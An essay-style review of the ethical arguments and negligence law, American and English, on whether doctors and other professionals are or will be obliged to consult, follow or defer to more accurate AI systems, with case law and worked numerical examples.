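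Recent ethicists more often predict that doctors will have a duty to use AI than claim that they already have one. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) suggests that if AI agents come to outperform doctors at tasks such as diagnosis, people may see a failure to use them as professional negligence. The paper relies on the idea that new abilities create new obligations, just as doctors could be blamed for failing to order a scan only once scanners existed.

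In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025), Robert Sparrow and Joshua Hatherley write that whenever machines bring about better outcomes for patients than humans doing the same task, "it will be obligatory to defer to the machines". They also expect that hospitals may be obliged to buy only the best AI available. They make this concession even though much of their article is about what medicine could lose by relying on AI.

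The four steps support the three grades of the duty to different degrees. They make a strong case for consulting the AI, since the doctor can still disagree. The case for following it also requires that the doctor's disagreements usually make things worse. The case for stepping aside requires the stronger claim that even carefully chosen overrides do more harm than good.

The oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and others come close to asserting this last premise in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. They argue that for tasks such as diagnosis and prescribing, AI alone is likely to give better care than doctors alone or doctors working with AI. Emanuel told Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026) that as the AI improves, a doctor's correction becomes more likely to be an error.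 Suppose a system is wrong about one patient in a thousand and a doctor overrides it for ten of the thousand. At least nine of those overrides are mistakes, so the doctor turns one error into nine or more.

Anyone who accepts both the four steps and the forecast by Emanuel and his co-authors is close to concluding that doctors who stay involved are acting unethically, though Emanuel's group doesn't say so. Eric Topol, who helped organise the doctors' letter supporting driverless cars, objected that the studies the group cites weren't based on real-world medicine, so its claim "remains unproven". Some of the co-authors also have financial interests. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and his son Neal, another co-author, runs a virtual primary care company. Doctors have a stake too. In a survey reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*,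 99 percent said physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations.

### Scarce doctors and slow decisions

Two versions of the argument don't require the AI to be more accurate than a doctor. The first applies where people can't see a doctor. Vota (2025), in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?*, argues that withholding generative AI from health systems in low- and middle-income countries will soon be as indefensible as denying any other life-saving intervention. Vota also says that AI now outperforms doctors at diagnosis, but the argument from scarcity doesn't depend on that claim, because if the alternative is no medical advice, the AI only has to be better than nothing.

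That is a lower standard, though bad advice can still fail to meet it, for example by persuading someone with appendicitis to stay at home. The scarcity version applies mainly to governments, funders and health systems, since there is no doctor present who could refuse to use the AI. It does little to challenge human final authority, because the AI would serve patients who have no human to make the decision.

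The second version concerns speed. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standard*, argue that speed and cost-effectiveness can justify asking for less accuracy from AI than from humans. Some treatments work much better if they start early. Imagine 100 patients with a condition that doctors identify in 96 of them after an hour, and that an AI system identifies in 90 of them within a minute. If treatment saves 60 percent of the identified patients when it starts at once and 50 percent after an hour, the AI saves 54 people and the doctors save 48. (This ignores false alarms, which could reverse the result if the treatment is dangerous.)

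In this example, the doctor's duty is to use the *less* accurate system. This suggests that accuracy was a proxy in the four steps for how patients fare. Sparrow and Hatherley's principle gives the right answer here because it refers to better outcomes, unlike a rule that doctors must always follow the most accurate source.

### Black boxes

Many of the most accurate systems are black boxes: even their developers can't say why they produced a particular output. Some philosophers argue that doctors should not rely on them in ordinary care, however accurate they are, because good care requires explanation. Patients are more likely to accept an upsetting diagnosis if someone can tell them how the doctor reached it. They need to understand their options to give informed consent, and they are more likely to put up with a drug's side effects if they know why they are taking it.

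This view makes two exceptions. A doctor may use a black box when they can confirm its answer for themselves, as a writer checks a spellchecker's suggestion, or when a patient's condition is so desperate that a chance of recovery matters more than an explanation.

The spellchecker exception is compatible with a duty to consult, since a doctor can run the system first and then check whether its answer makes sense. But it rules out acting on an output when the doctor can't confirm it. A more accurate system may help most in those cases, because it has detected something the doctor can't see, and a clear explanation is of little use to a patient if the diagnosis is wrong.

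In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors already use treatments nobody can fully explain, such as lithium, which they have prescribed for decades to stabilise patients' moods. Those who want medical AI to be explainable reply that a doctor can still give reasons for prescribing lithium. The doctor can look up the trials, see what sort of patients took part and how many improved, and explain why the drug suits this patient. With a black-box AI, the doctor doesn't know which facts about the patient affected the prediction.

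That is a real difference, but good testing would narrow it. If researchers had tried a diagnostic system on thousands of patients, a doctor could say how often it was right about people of a similar age with similar symptoms. Patients accept surgery on this sort of evidence. Grove and Meehl imagine asking a doctor how often an operation succeeds and getting the unsatisfactory reply that every patient is unique, so percentages don't matter.

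The objection is stronger when a system recommends a treatment. A ranking of cancer treatments might favour a longer life over a more comfortable one without the doctor or the patient realising it. A success rate doesn't show how success was defined. The doctor therefore needs to know what outcome the system is designed to achieve, even if nobody can trace how it produced its recommendation.

Requiring explanations can also do harm. BMJ's *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?* (2024) discusses explainable AI, or XAI, which tries to give reasons for a system's output. Those reasons can be wrong, and doctors in an emergency often have no time to check them, so a misleading explanation could hurt a patient.

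### Care beyond accuracy

Sparrow and Hatherley accept a duty to defer to machines that bring better outcomes, but worry that more accurate medicine could be less caring. Hirmiz (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, lists five duties of clinicians that have little to do with accuracy: compassion, recognition of the patient, communication, creating trust and respecting autonomy. Hirmiz argues that AI has limited capacity to fulfil any of them and so shouldn't replace clinicians. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) adds that trusting a doctor places the doctor under an obligation, and that an AI system can't bear obligations.

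Grove and Meehl anticipated part of this objection. They argue that a doctor who picks penicillin because studies show it works better than another drug can still be kind to the patient, since choosing a treatment and talking about it are separate tasks. They add that an expert who uses a worse method because it feels warmer is treating the patient as a means to the expert's own emotional satisfaction.

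This argument is persuasive for diagnosis. A frightened patient may need comfort from a human, but that doesn't justify relying on the human's guess about what is wrong when a system could diagnose it more reliably. In an address to fellow psychologists in the mid-1950s, Meehl granted that clinicians have some nearly irreplaceable powers because they are the same kind of creature as their patients, but he didn't think those powers would show in prediction.

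The two tasks are harder to separate when the patient has to choose. A doctor may learn only in conversation that a pianist would rather accept a slightly higher risk of relapse than lose feeling in their fingers. Even the most accurate forecast of survival can't determine what that patient should do. Gerdes (2025), in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, warns that medicine may compromise its ethical principles if it shifts toward sorting patients by calculated risk. The pianist's case shows how that could happen. But the pianist also needs an accurate forecast to choose, so the case doesn't excuse a doctor who withholds one.

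### Who may refuse

The argument about driving depended on the risk that drivers impose on other people. A patient who refuses AI mostly puts only themselves at risk. Competent adults may refuse even life-saving treatment, so it would be odd if they couldn't refuse a diagnostic tool. The doctor's duty to use AI exists for the patient's sake, and the patient can release the doctor from it. (An infectious patient is different, because a missed diagnosis could harm others.)

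Refusing AI doesn't give a patient an unlimited claim on a human's time. The World Medical Association supports human-only assessments only where they are feasible, and a hospital with one radiologist might reasonably say that they aren't. Patients also can't refuse something they don't know about. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that doctors have no general duty to tell patients when they use it, and that compulsory disclosure might help others escape accountability for misusing a system. If doctors follow this advice, the right to refuse will mean little to patients who never think to ask. But a doctor who knows that a particular patient would object should surely tell that patient that AI is being used.

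Doctors who reject a more accurate prediction are in a weaker position than patients who reject one for themselves, because the doctors put someone else at risk. They can't simply appeal to their professional freedom. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* argues that this freedom comes from the duty to promote the patient's health and never entitled doctors to treat patients however they wish. A doctor who dislikes the software has no more right to withhold it than to withhold an effective drug.

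A better reason for ignoring a prediction is that nobody has tested the system on patients like this one. Grove and Meehl addressed the same objection to formulas developed in other clinics. They replied that a doctor needs some positive reason to think the patients are very different, and that most doctors have never tested their own judgment on those patients either. They proposed recording how the formula and the doctors each did over a few hundred cases. They were equally skeptical of experts who thought they were better than average but had no track record to show it.

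If a doctor has a good reason to reject an AI's output, the patient should usually hear about the disagreement and be able to take part in the decision. An unconscious stroke patient can't do either, so the doctor has to choose between the system's judgment and their own, and should prefer their own only for a reason the patient would accept.

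## The case that negligence law will require professionals to use superior AI

Some legal scholars expect American courts to start ordering doctors to pay damages for failing to use a better predictor, whether or not the doctors accept the ethical argument for using it. They think this could happen without new legislation, because negligence law already requires people to take precautions against serious harm when the burden is small. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, two law professors and a computer scientist, make the most detailed prediction in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019). They argue that once AI systems are demonstrably better at diagnosis than doctors, existing malpractice law will require doctors to use them.

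How soon negligence law could require professionals to use superior AI depends partly on the legal weight given to custom. If doing what most colleagues do is a complete defence, professionals don't have to use AI until most of their colleagues do.

### Tugboats without radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off the New Jersey coast. Each tug lost a barge. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the federal judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the tugs were at fault.

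Radio forecasts had warned of strengthening winds, and four other tows on the same route had taken shelter. The tugs Montrose and Hooper sailed on because their crews had missed the forecasts. The only radios aboard belonged to the crews and didn't work. The owner hadn't supplied any, and according to the *Hooper* opinion, only one line equipped its tugs with radios.

Hand held the tugs liable for not carrying reliable radios, which cost little and gave barges a great deal of protection. He wrote that a careful business usually does what other businesses do, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, so courts must in the end decide what care requires.

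Lawyers cite the case for the rule that even a universal custom is no defence, but Hand did not need that rule, because some tugs had radios and others did not, so there was no custom to overrule. He thought it enough that some owners had considered radios necessary, and concluded that they were right "and the others too slack". By the same reasoning, adoption of AI by a few professionals could be used as evidence that those who waited were negligent.

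### The Hand formula and a second reading of a scan

Fifteen years later Hand put the reasoning into algebra in a case about a barge called the Anna C. In January 1944 the barge broke loose in New York Harbor and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Tugs with pumps were nearby and could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left the evening before, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

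In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P times L. Hand accepted that the attendant had to be able to go ashore sometimes, so the owner didn't need someone aboard at all times. But on a short January day in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

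A hospital could apply the formula to an AI system that gives a second reading of emergency head scans. P is the chance that the system prevents an injury, since it won't prevent every error. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the hospital's radiologists miss a bleed, with serious consequences, in one of every 2,000 scans, and that the AI would lead them to correct half of those errors. It would then prevent one injury in every 4,000 scans. If the average injury costs $400,000, counting treatment, lost earnings and suffering, the second reading is worth $100 a scan.

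The burden includes more than the price of the software. Radiologists have to recheck whatever the AI flags, and some flags are false alarms that delay treatment. Suppose this costs $30 a scan.

| Price of the AI per scan | Total burden (B) | Expected harm avoided (PL) | Does the formula require it? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| $120 | $150 | $100 | No |
| $60 | $90 | $100 | Yes |
| $5 | $35 | $100 | Yes |

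A hospital that was right to decline the AI at $120 could be negligent for declining it a year later if the price has dropped below $70, even though the AI is no more accurate.

Falling prices also extend the duty to rarer dangers. At a total burden of $150 per scan, the AI has to prevent a $400,000 injury at least once in about 2,700 scans to be worth requiring. At $35, once in about 11,400 scans is enough.

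But the burden includes the cost of handling false alarms as well as the price of the software. If false alarms cost the hospital $110 a scan, the formula wouldn't require it to use the system even if the software were free. Applying the formula also requires putting a dollar value on irreversible brain damage, and a higher or lower value could reverse the result. Hand offered the algebra to clarify the idea and put no numbers into it himself.

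### Doctors and custom

For most of the twentieth century, doctors could defend themselves against negligence claims by showing that they had followed custom, which tug owners could not do. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) recounts that American doctors were subject to the same rule as everyone else around 1900, and won the privilege of setting their own legal standard as their social status rose. Courts justified this mainly on the grounds that jurors weren't qualified to condemn a practice that most doctors followed, and that doctors could be trusted to put patients' interests ahead of their own income.

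The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a Washington State Supreme Court decision. Barbara Helling had gone to two eye doctors for years about problems with her contact lenses. They first measured the pressure in her eyes in October 1968, when she was 32, and found glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. By then she had lost her peripheral vision. One of the doctors testified that she had probably had the disease for at least ten years. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession didn't routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had glaucoma.

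The court held the doctors negligent anyway, without leaving the question to a jury. The test was cheap and harmless, and it could have caught the disease in time to save her sight. Justice Utter, joined by two colleagues, agreed that the doctors should pay but was uneasy about calling them negligent, because it seemed to him to impose "a stigma of moral blame" on people who had taken all the precautions their profession commonly prescribed. He preferred strict liability, under which someone pays for an injury without being at fault.

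*Helling* is a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears. The majority stressed that the pressure test involved no judgment and could detect the disease beyond doubt, but an AI's flag on a brain scan may be wrong, and a radiologist has to judge whether it is. No other court followed the decision directly, according to a history that Froomkin and colleagues quote.

Even so, many states no longer treat custom as decisive. By 2000, Peters had found that twelve jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine more had adopted a reasonable-doctor test. Most states' standard jury instructions now use a test of that kind, though an exact count is nearly impossible because decisions within a state often conflict. Other states still defer to custom. In 2017, Wisconsin's highest court upheld a decision that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

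Peters welcomes the change because custom can protect outdated medicine. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict blood sugar control reduces diabetes complications, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of tests each year. He also points out that a standard based on custom threatens innovators. Radiologists could be liable for departing from normal practice if they were among the first to rely on AI or, years later, among the last to work without it.

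### The new restatement

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes restatements, which summarise areas of law and sometimes try to improve them. Courts often follow restatements but don't have to. The institute approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law in May 2024, according to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025).

Under section 5, a doctor's care is reasonable if other providers of the same kind would consider it competent in the circumstances. *Regarded as Competent* (Nikolic 2026) explains that custom is evidence of this standard but is no longer the standard. A radiologist who read scans without AI could not win just by showing that most radiologists did the same, if those radiologists regarded the practice as substandard.

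This is far from *Hooper*, because the profession's opinion still matters more than a judge's own weighing of costs and benefits. In one of the restatement's illustrations, whose facts are close to *Helling*, the patient relies on a common-sense argument about costs and benefits, calls no expert witness, and loses. A patient who offered only the arithmetic in the table above would presumably lose too.

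Guidelines alone wouldn't solve the patient's problem. Suppose a radiologists' society recommended AI for every emergency head scan. Under section 6, a doctor could use compliance with an authoritative guideline as a defence, but a patient could not prove negligence just by showing that the doctor had ignored one. The institute reasoned that guidelines often recommend more than competence requires. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* is a reply to two institute members, Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, who called this unequal treatment unfair.

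Doctors who resist AI could also rely on the respectable-minority doctrine, which protects an approach that a respectable group of professionals accepts even if most do not. In one of the restatement's illustrations, a surgeon uses an older tourniquet technique that the patient's expert says damages nerves. The surgeon isn't negligent, because a respectable minority of competent doctors still uses the technique.

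Nikolic argues that the restatement gives too little guidance on what should happen when strong evidence shows that such a practice causes avoidable harm. He thinks the law should then stop protecting it. This would apply to radiologists who kept reading scans alone after trials had shown AI-assisted reading to be safer. Froomkin and colleagues assume that the doctrine would not protect doctors who were merely unwilling to modernise. If courts read the restatement more generously, a respectable group of holdouts could delay a duty to use AI for years.

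### Why AI might become the standard quickly

The legal standard of care in medicine has sometimes changed quickly. In 1910 a Washington court declined to treat a doctor's failure to take an x-ray as plain negligence, after hearing that doctors used x-rays only "as a matter of extreme care". By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to x-ray an injured eye could support a negligence claim. Automated defibrillators, which restart the heart, became the standard for first responders in 1988, about a decade after the first articles on their clinical use.

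Froomkin and colleagues expect AI to face fewer obstacles than most medical inventions. A new implant may fail years later, and a new invasive test may have side effects. Surgeons need training in a new operation, and patients may sue if that training was inadequate. Not every clinic can afford an advanced scanner. Any of these problems could lead a cautious doctor to delay adopting an invention and a court to excuse the delay.

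Diagnostic AI avoids much of this because it is a service. The software can run anywhere, so a rural clinic needs only to collect the patient's data in digital form and send it off. Unless the price is extortionate, the clinic can't claim that the technology was out of reach. (Even expensive equipment can become compulsory in practice. An MRI machine can cost $3 million, but because many patients share the cost, failing to use one is often malpractice.)

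Doctors would face legal pressure to use AI at different times in different states. Where courts ask what a reasonable doctor would do, the pressure would be strong as soon as the evidence for AI was clear. Where following custom is still a defence, it would be weak until AI was in common use nationally in the doctor's specialty, after which late adopters would face strong pressure.

Froomkin and colleagues argue that a hospital, as well as its doctors, would face negligence claims if it relied on human diagnosticians when a better AI system was available. They predict that hospitals and insurers, which often have to pay when doctors err, will soon require doctors to use AI at least as an assistant. Most doctors would then not decide for themselves whether to use it.

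### The risk of overriding

The duty described so far is to consult AI. Froomkin and colleagues think the same law would also push doctors to defer to it, because a doctor who overrides a system with a much better success rate takes "a terrible malpractice risk".

A doctor who follows the system and turns out to be wrong can cite its record to argue that relying on it was reasonable. Once AI is the standard of care, that doctor has met the standard, unless the output was so absurd that any competent doctor would have noticed. But if a doctor overrides the system and turns out to be wrong, they have to explain why they trusted their own judgment over that of a more accurate system. Courts see only the overrides that go wrong, because a correct override leaves no injured patient to sue.

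A duty to follow the AI would have an exception for clear mistakes. Froomkin and colleagues write that a doctor who believes the machine's diagnosis is wrong has a duty to step in. They also suggest that most doctors should follow a plausible AI diagnosis even if they think their own is better. A doctor therefore has to distinguish a wrong diagnosis from a plausible one that they find less convincing than their own, and may have to defend that distinction in court.

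The legal standard could eventually stop requiring a human check. If a doctor and an AI together do better than the AI alone, Froomkin and colleagues expect the law to require both, unless the combination is too expensive. The Hand formula shows when it would be. If a much better AI now read the invented hospital's scans, and a radiologist's check prevented one further $400,000 injury in every 20,000 scans, the check would be worth $20 a scan. If it cost $50, the formula wouldn't require it. The hospital could then drop the radiologist but wouldn't have to, since the check would still prevent some injuries.

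Froomkin and colleagues think existing law leads to this future, but they regard it as dangerous and propose changing the law to keep doctors involved.

The weakest part of their prediction is their definition of "superior". They require only that the AI be more accurate "to a statistically significant degree", meaning that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With enough scans, a tiny improvement can pass that test. An AI that prevented one $400,000 injury in 40,000 scans would be worth $10 a scan, less than the $30 it costs to deal with its flags. They also assume, for simplicity, that the AI reduces either missed diagnoses or false alarms without increasing the other. A real system may catch more bleeds by raising more alarms, and a court would have to weigh the extra bleeds caught against the extra false alarms.

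Courts can also require a technology too soon. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of a baby's heartbeat during labour would halve deaths, intellectual disability and cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those hopes, but the malpractice verdicts continued, and doctors use the monitors in about 85 percent of American births. If courts made the same mistake with an AI system, doctors would have a legal reason to keep using it after the evidence no longer supported it.

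### The reasonable computer

Froomkin and colleagues predict what existing law will do, while the law professor Ryan Abbott, in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), proposes changing the negligence standard.

Abbott starts with an imbalance in the law. Someone injured by a human driver usually has to prove negligence, while the supplier of a self-driving car that injures someone is probably strictly liable. A company that replaces a driver with a safer machine may take on more liability, which discourages it from preventing accidents. Abbott would judge the machine's conduct by the negligence standard whenever the supplier can show that the machine is safer than a reasonable person.

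Abbott argues that once computers are safer than people and practical to substitute for them, courts should judge people by what a computer would have done. Suppose a child runs into the road, and an attentive driver brakes as fast as a human can but still hits the child. A self-driving car would have stopped in time. The driver would not be liable under ordinary negligence law, but would be under Abbott's rule.

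Abbott thinks this requirement follows from how the law already treats clumsy people. In the nineteenth century, Oliver Wendell Holmes explained that someone born "hasty and awkward" must still meet the standard of an ordinary careful person, because innocent clumsiness hurts their neighbours as much as carelessness does. Abbott argues that everyone is hasty and awkward compared with a good enough computer.

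His rule doesn't require anyone to use AI, out of respect for freedom, but it makes people who do the task themselves liable for harm that a computer would have avoided. A driver could keep driving and buy insurance against those accidents. Eventually, when computers cause very little harm, people who still do the task themselves would have to pay for nearly all the harm they cause.

Abbott's rule could expose professionals to heavy liability. The imaginary radiologist misreads 40 scans, 32 of which the AI reads correctly. The radiologist would be liable for any of those 32 errors that injured a patient, however carefully they had read the scan. They would get no credit for the 12 scans that only they read correctly, because those patients have no injury to sue over. A radiologist could escape most of this liability by adopting the AI's answer every time, but those 12 patients' scans would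 then be misread.

It is also unclear which computer should set the standard. The best self-driving car on the market might have stopped for the child where an average one would not have. Judging drivers by the best system would make them liable for failing to match something few people own. Judging them by an average system would be closer to how the law treats people now.

### Lawyers, architects and engineers

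Lawyers face a milder version of the same question. The American Bar Association, the largest national lawyers' organisation, addressed it in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which applies its model ethics rules to generative AI. The association thought it conceivable that lawyers will eventually have to use such tools to do certain tasks competently. For now, it expects them to learn enough about the relevant tools to make an informed choice, and to check the output as carefully as the tool and the task require. Professional bodies enforce these ethics rules through discipline, and breaking one doesn't automatically make a lawyer negligent.

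In *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.* (2018), an Ontario judge deciding how much of the winner's legal bill the loser should pay remarked that the winner's lawyers would have spent much less time preparing if they had used AI. Nobody had accused the lawyers of negligence or suggested that AI would have given a better answer. In *Drummond v. Cadillac Fairview*, another Ontario costs ruling from the same year, the judge called computer-assisted legal research a necessity and allowed a claim for its cost, but did not fault anyone for failing to use AI. These rulings suggest that lawyers may come under pressure over their bills before anyone sues them for malpractice, since a client or a losing opponent can object to paying for hours that software would have saved.

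Custom protects architects and engineers more than it protects product manufacturers. Clark Hill's *Navigating the AI revolution* (2025), a law firm's commentary, explains that courts compare a design professional with peers of good standing and don't demand the best available technology. An engineer could therefore meet the standard with ordinary methods even if a safer tool existed. In product liability, by contrast, courts ask what was feasible.

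Clark Hill expects AI to narrow this gap as reliable tools become widely available, and suggests that refusing to use them may soon look like refusing to use computer-aided design. It cites no case of this happening, and lawyers who advise construction firms have a reason to warn them early. Clark Hill still says the engineer remains in charge and must exercise judgment and be able to explain the design, rather than rubber-stamp the AI's output.

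### American law in late 2026

As of October 2025, no American court was known to have held a doctor negligent for not using AI. Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics that there had been no documented U.S. malpractice case in which AI was central to the claim. In May 2026, Physicians Practice still described liability for not using AI as a future possibility.

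In Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation* (2025), the attorney Annmarie Giblin describes a hypothetical clinic that could have used AI to check a mammogram, chose not to, and missed a cancer that the AI would have caught. She thinks that choice could one day be malpractice, but that the law doesn't yet treat it that way. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit, expects lawsuits once professional groups write AI into their guidelines. He also thinks that providers who don't use AI should tell patients so and get their consent, whereas the disclosure debate is usually about whether doctors must tell patients when they do use it.

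Insurers have not yet behaved as Froomkin and colleagues predicted. Some have added terms for medical practices that rely heavily on AI, often limiting cover to uses approved by the Food and Drug Administration and excluding experimental features. These insurers worry more about doctors using the wrong AI than about doctors not using AI at all.

The mammogram patient would also have trouble using the AI's output as evidence. Her lawyer might run the old images through the system and show the jury that it flagged the tumour. But David Simon, the law professor who stresses how widely a specialty has adopted AI, told Medical Economics that an AI's output could show what the standard of care required only if AI was already the standard of care.

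What she would have to prove depends on where she lives. New York's highest court has called customary practice the "touchstone" of malpractice, so she would probably need to show there that clinics ordinarily use AI to read mammograms. In a state where the standard is what a reasonable doctor would do, an expert could testify that a reasonable clinic would have used AI even if most did not. In a state that adopted section 5 of the restatement, the expert would have to testify that similar providers nationwide no longer consider it competent to read mammograms without AI. The clinic could argue that its resources were limited, which section 5 allows courts to consider, but that argument becomes less convincing as the price of a second reading falls.

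## The case that accuracy alone creates no duty

Berz, writing about English law, thinks a doctor doesn't automatically breach the duty of care by declining to defer to a machine that outperforms the average doctor, because negligence depends on what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on at the time. This conflicts with the prediction that malpractice law will require doctors to use superior AI, which assumes that courts will treat a better success rate as reason enough to change what doctors must do. Berz still thinks doctors will have duties to use AI and even to follow it once a tool satisfies some further conditions.

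### Bolam, Bolitho and Marriott

In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient was severely injured by convulsions during electroconvulsive therapy. The doctors had neither given him a relaxant drug nor held him down. Medical practice varied at the time, and the hospital won. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. A radiologist who reads scans without AI therefore doesn't have to show that this is the best method, only that a responsible body of radiologists considers it acceptable.

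*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limits this protection. A child had died after a doctor failed to insert a breathing tube. The defendant won again, but the House of Lords held that the supporting medical opinion must withstand logical analysis. Where a practice involves a trade-off, the experts who defend it must have weighed the risks against the benefits.

Courts can apply this limit to doctors who don't use available technology. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), in which a man injured his head in a fall and his GP, who later examined him at home, didn't send him back to hospital. A dangerous bleed was unlikely, but the possible harm was grave and the hospital had the equipment to look for one. The court found the decision to leave him at home indefensible, although a medical expert had supported it.

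A patient could use the same reasoning against a radiologist who refused AI. Suppose a hospital owns a system that flags brain bleeds, and a radiologist leaves it off and misses one. Even if colleagues testified that they leave it off too, a court could ask why. The radiologist might show that they had weighed the risks and benefits by explaining that the system raises so many false alarms that it delays urgent scans, but not by saying that radiologists have always managed without it.

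*Marriott* has limits as a precedent for AI, though. Nobody doubted that a hospital scan could find a bleed, but experts may disagree about whether a new AI system works. Those who give reasons for their doubts are being logical. *Marriott* would help patients most once the evidence had settled that disagreement. Even then, it supports only a duty to consult the system, because the GP's mistake was failing to get more information.

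### Berz's two stages

Berz separates the decision to adopt a tool from the decision to act on a particular output, and asks for different information at each stage.

Before adopting a tool, doctors need to know what it is for, where its training data came from, how its makers tested it and where it performs badly. Berz calls this pre-deployment transparency. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* shows why a general claim that "AI" beats radiologists isn't enough. Researchers ran seven AI systems on chest X-rays from the same 5,235 patients. The most sensitive system detected 77.8 percent of the lung cancers and the least sensitive 20.8 percent. Three systems found more tumours than the radiologists' reports had, and four found fewer. The number of extra false alarms ranged from 10 to 2,039.

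The second stage requires post-deployment interpretability, which means the doctor can understand in clinical terms why the tool produced this output for this patient. Showing only "malignancy risk: 0.72" would fail. Berz would have the screen also show which features of the patient drove the estimate (such as the lesion's size and growth rate), how uncertain the estimate is, and whether the patient is unlike those in the training data. For images, a saliency map can highlight the regions that most influenced the result.

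In outline, Berz's conditions are these:

| | Doctors may | Doctors must | Doctors must not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use a tool** | if regulators have approved it, the patient has given informed consent and it suits the case | if a recognised body has also endorsed it and its makers have disclosed its scope, data and limits | if it lacks approval or the patient falls outside its intended use |
| **Rely on an output** | if a recognised body has endorsed the tool and the other evidence about the patient doesn't count against the output | if they can also interpret the output and have no good clinical reason to depart from it | if it conflicts with the clinical evidence, or if the stakes are grave, its basis is obscure and they haven't checked it another way |

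The recognised body Berz mostly has in mind is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether treatments and devices are effective enough and cheap enough for the National Health Service. Regulatory approval doesn't replace NICE's judgment, because it mainly concerns safety and technical compliance. Berz wants institutions to do most of this assessment because a single doctor can't. NHS guidance lists 29 compliance steps for introducing an AI system, 20 of which are required by law.

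When a tool meets the conditions for a duty to use it, a doctor who declines has to explain why. Berz would accept that the tool was unavailable, that the patient's case differed materially from those it was designed for, or that the patient refused. A doctor who distrusts the tool would need evidence, such as a known bias in its training data, rather than unease or anecdotes.

Berz also expects doctors to record how they weighed an AI system's output against the clinical facts. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had breached its legal duty to measure noise levels. The court judged the injured worker's evidence generously and the employer's sceptically, because the breach had caused the gap in the evidence. Berz thinks courts could treat a hospital the same way if it should have kept an AI system's outputs but didn't.

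### Averages and the individual patient

Courts are already familiar with the difficulty of applying population figures to one person. In *XYZ v Schering Health Care* (2002), women sued the maker of a contraceptive pill over cardiovascular injuries. Even if a study shows that such injuries are more common among women who take a pill, some of those women would have had them anyway, and no one can tell from the study which ones.

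The court used a test called doubling of the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 women in every 100,000 have a blood clot without the pill and 25 do with it. The pill then accounts for 15 of the 25 clots, so there is a 60 percent chance that it caused any one of them. If the pill had exactly doubled the risk, to 20, the chance would be 50 percent. A woman whose risk more than doubled can therefore say that the pill probably caused her injury. But the test works only if the data are complete and sound, and Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024), an earlier piece by Berz, warns that an association may be a coincidence or have some other cause.

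Even good data can mislead if they lump different patients together. Imagine an AI tool that is better than doctors overall but worse for a minority whom its training data underrepresented:

| Patients | Number | Doctors' errors | AI's errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority | 9,000 | 360 (4%) | 135 (1.5%) |
| Minority | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 80 (8%) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 400 (4%) | 215 (2.15%) |

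Suppose a doctor working without the tool misdiagnoses a patient, who sues. Across all patients, the doctors' error rate is 1.86 times the AI's, which is less than double, so the claim would fail. But if the patient belongs to the majority, the right ratio is 2.67 and the claim would pass, so the overall figure gives the wrong answer. If the patient belongs to the minority, the overall figure hides the fact that using the AI would have doubled the risk of an error.

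Berz objects that a duty based on overall accuracy would sacrifice the few for the many. But in this example, using the AI for everyone wouldn't even minimize total errors. If doctors used the AI for the majority and their own judgment for the minority, there would be 175 errors instead of 215, so even someone who cared only about the total should want that exception. The example is therefore more a reason to measure accuracy group by group than to doubt that accuracy matters.

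The case is harder when nobody has tested the tool on the minority. Berz thinks that relying on it for those patients could be negligent. If makers know that the tool does worse for a group, doctors may also have to tell patients in that group before using it. Berz is less sure that doctors must say anything if the tool just hasn't been tested on the group. That is uncomfortable, because a patient would presumably want to know that too.

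Using *Schering* against a duty to use AI is problematic because the case was about causation, whereas breach is about what a doctor should have done beforehand, when probabilities are often all that anyone has. The court in *Marriott* reasoned from a small probability of a bleed and didn't need to know in advance whether the patient had one. Berz makes a better argument about breach, that doctors often can't work out the probability for an individual patient because they don't know enough about the tool.

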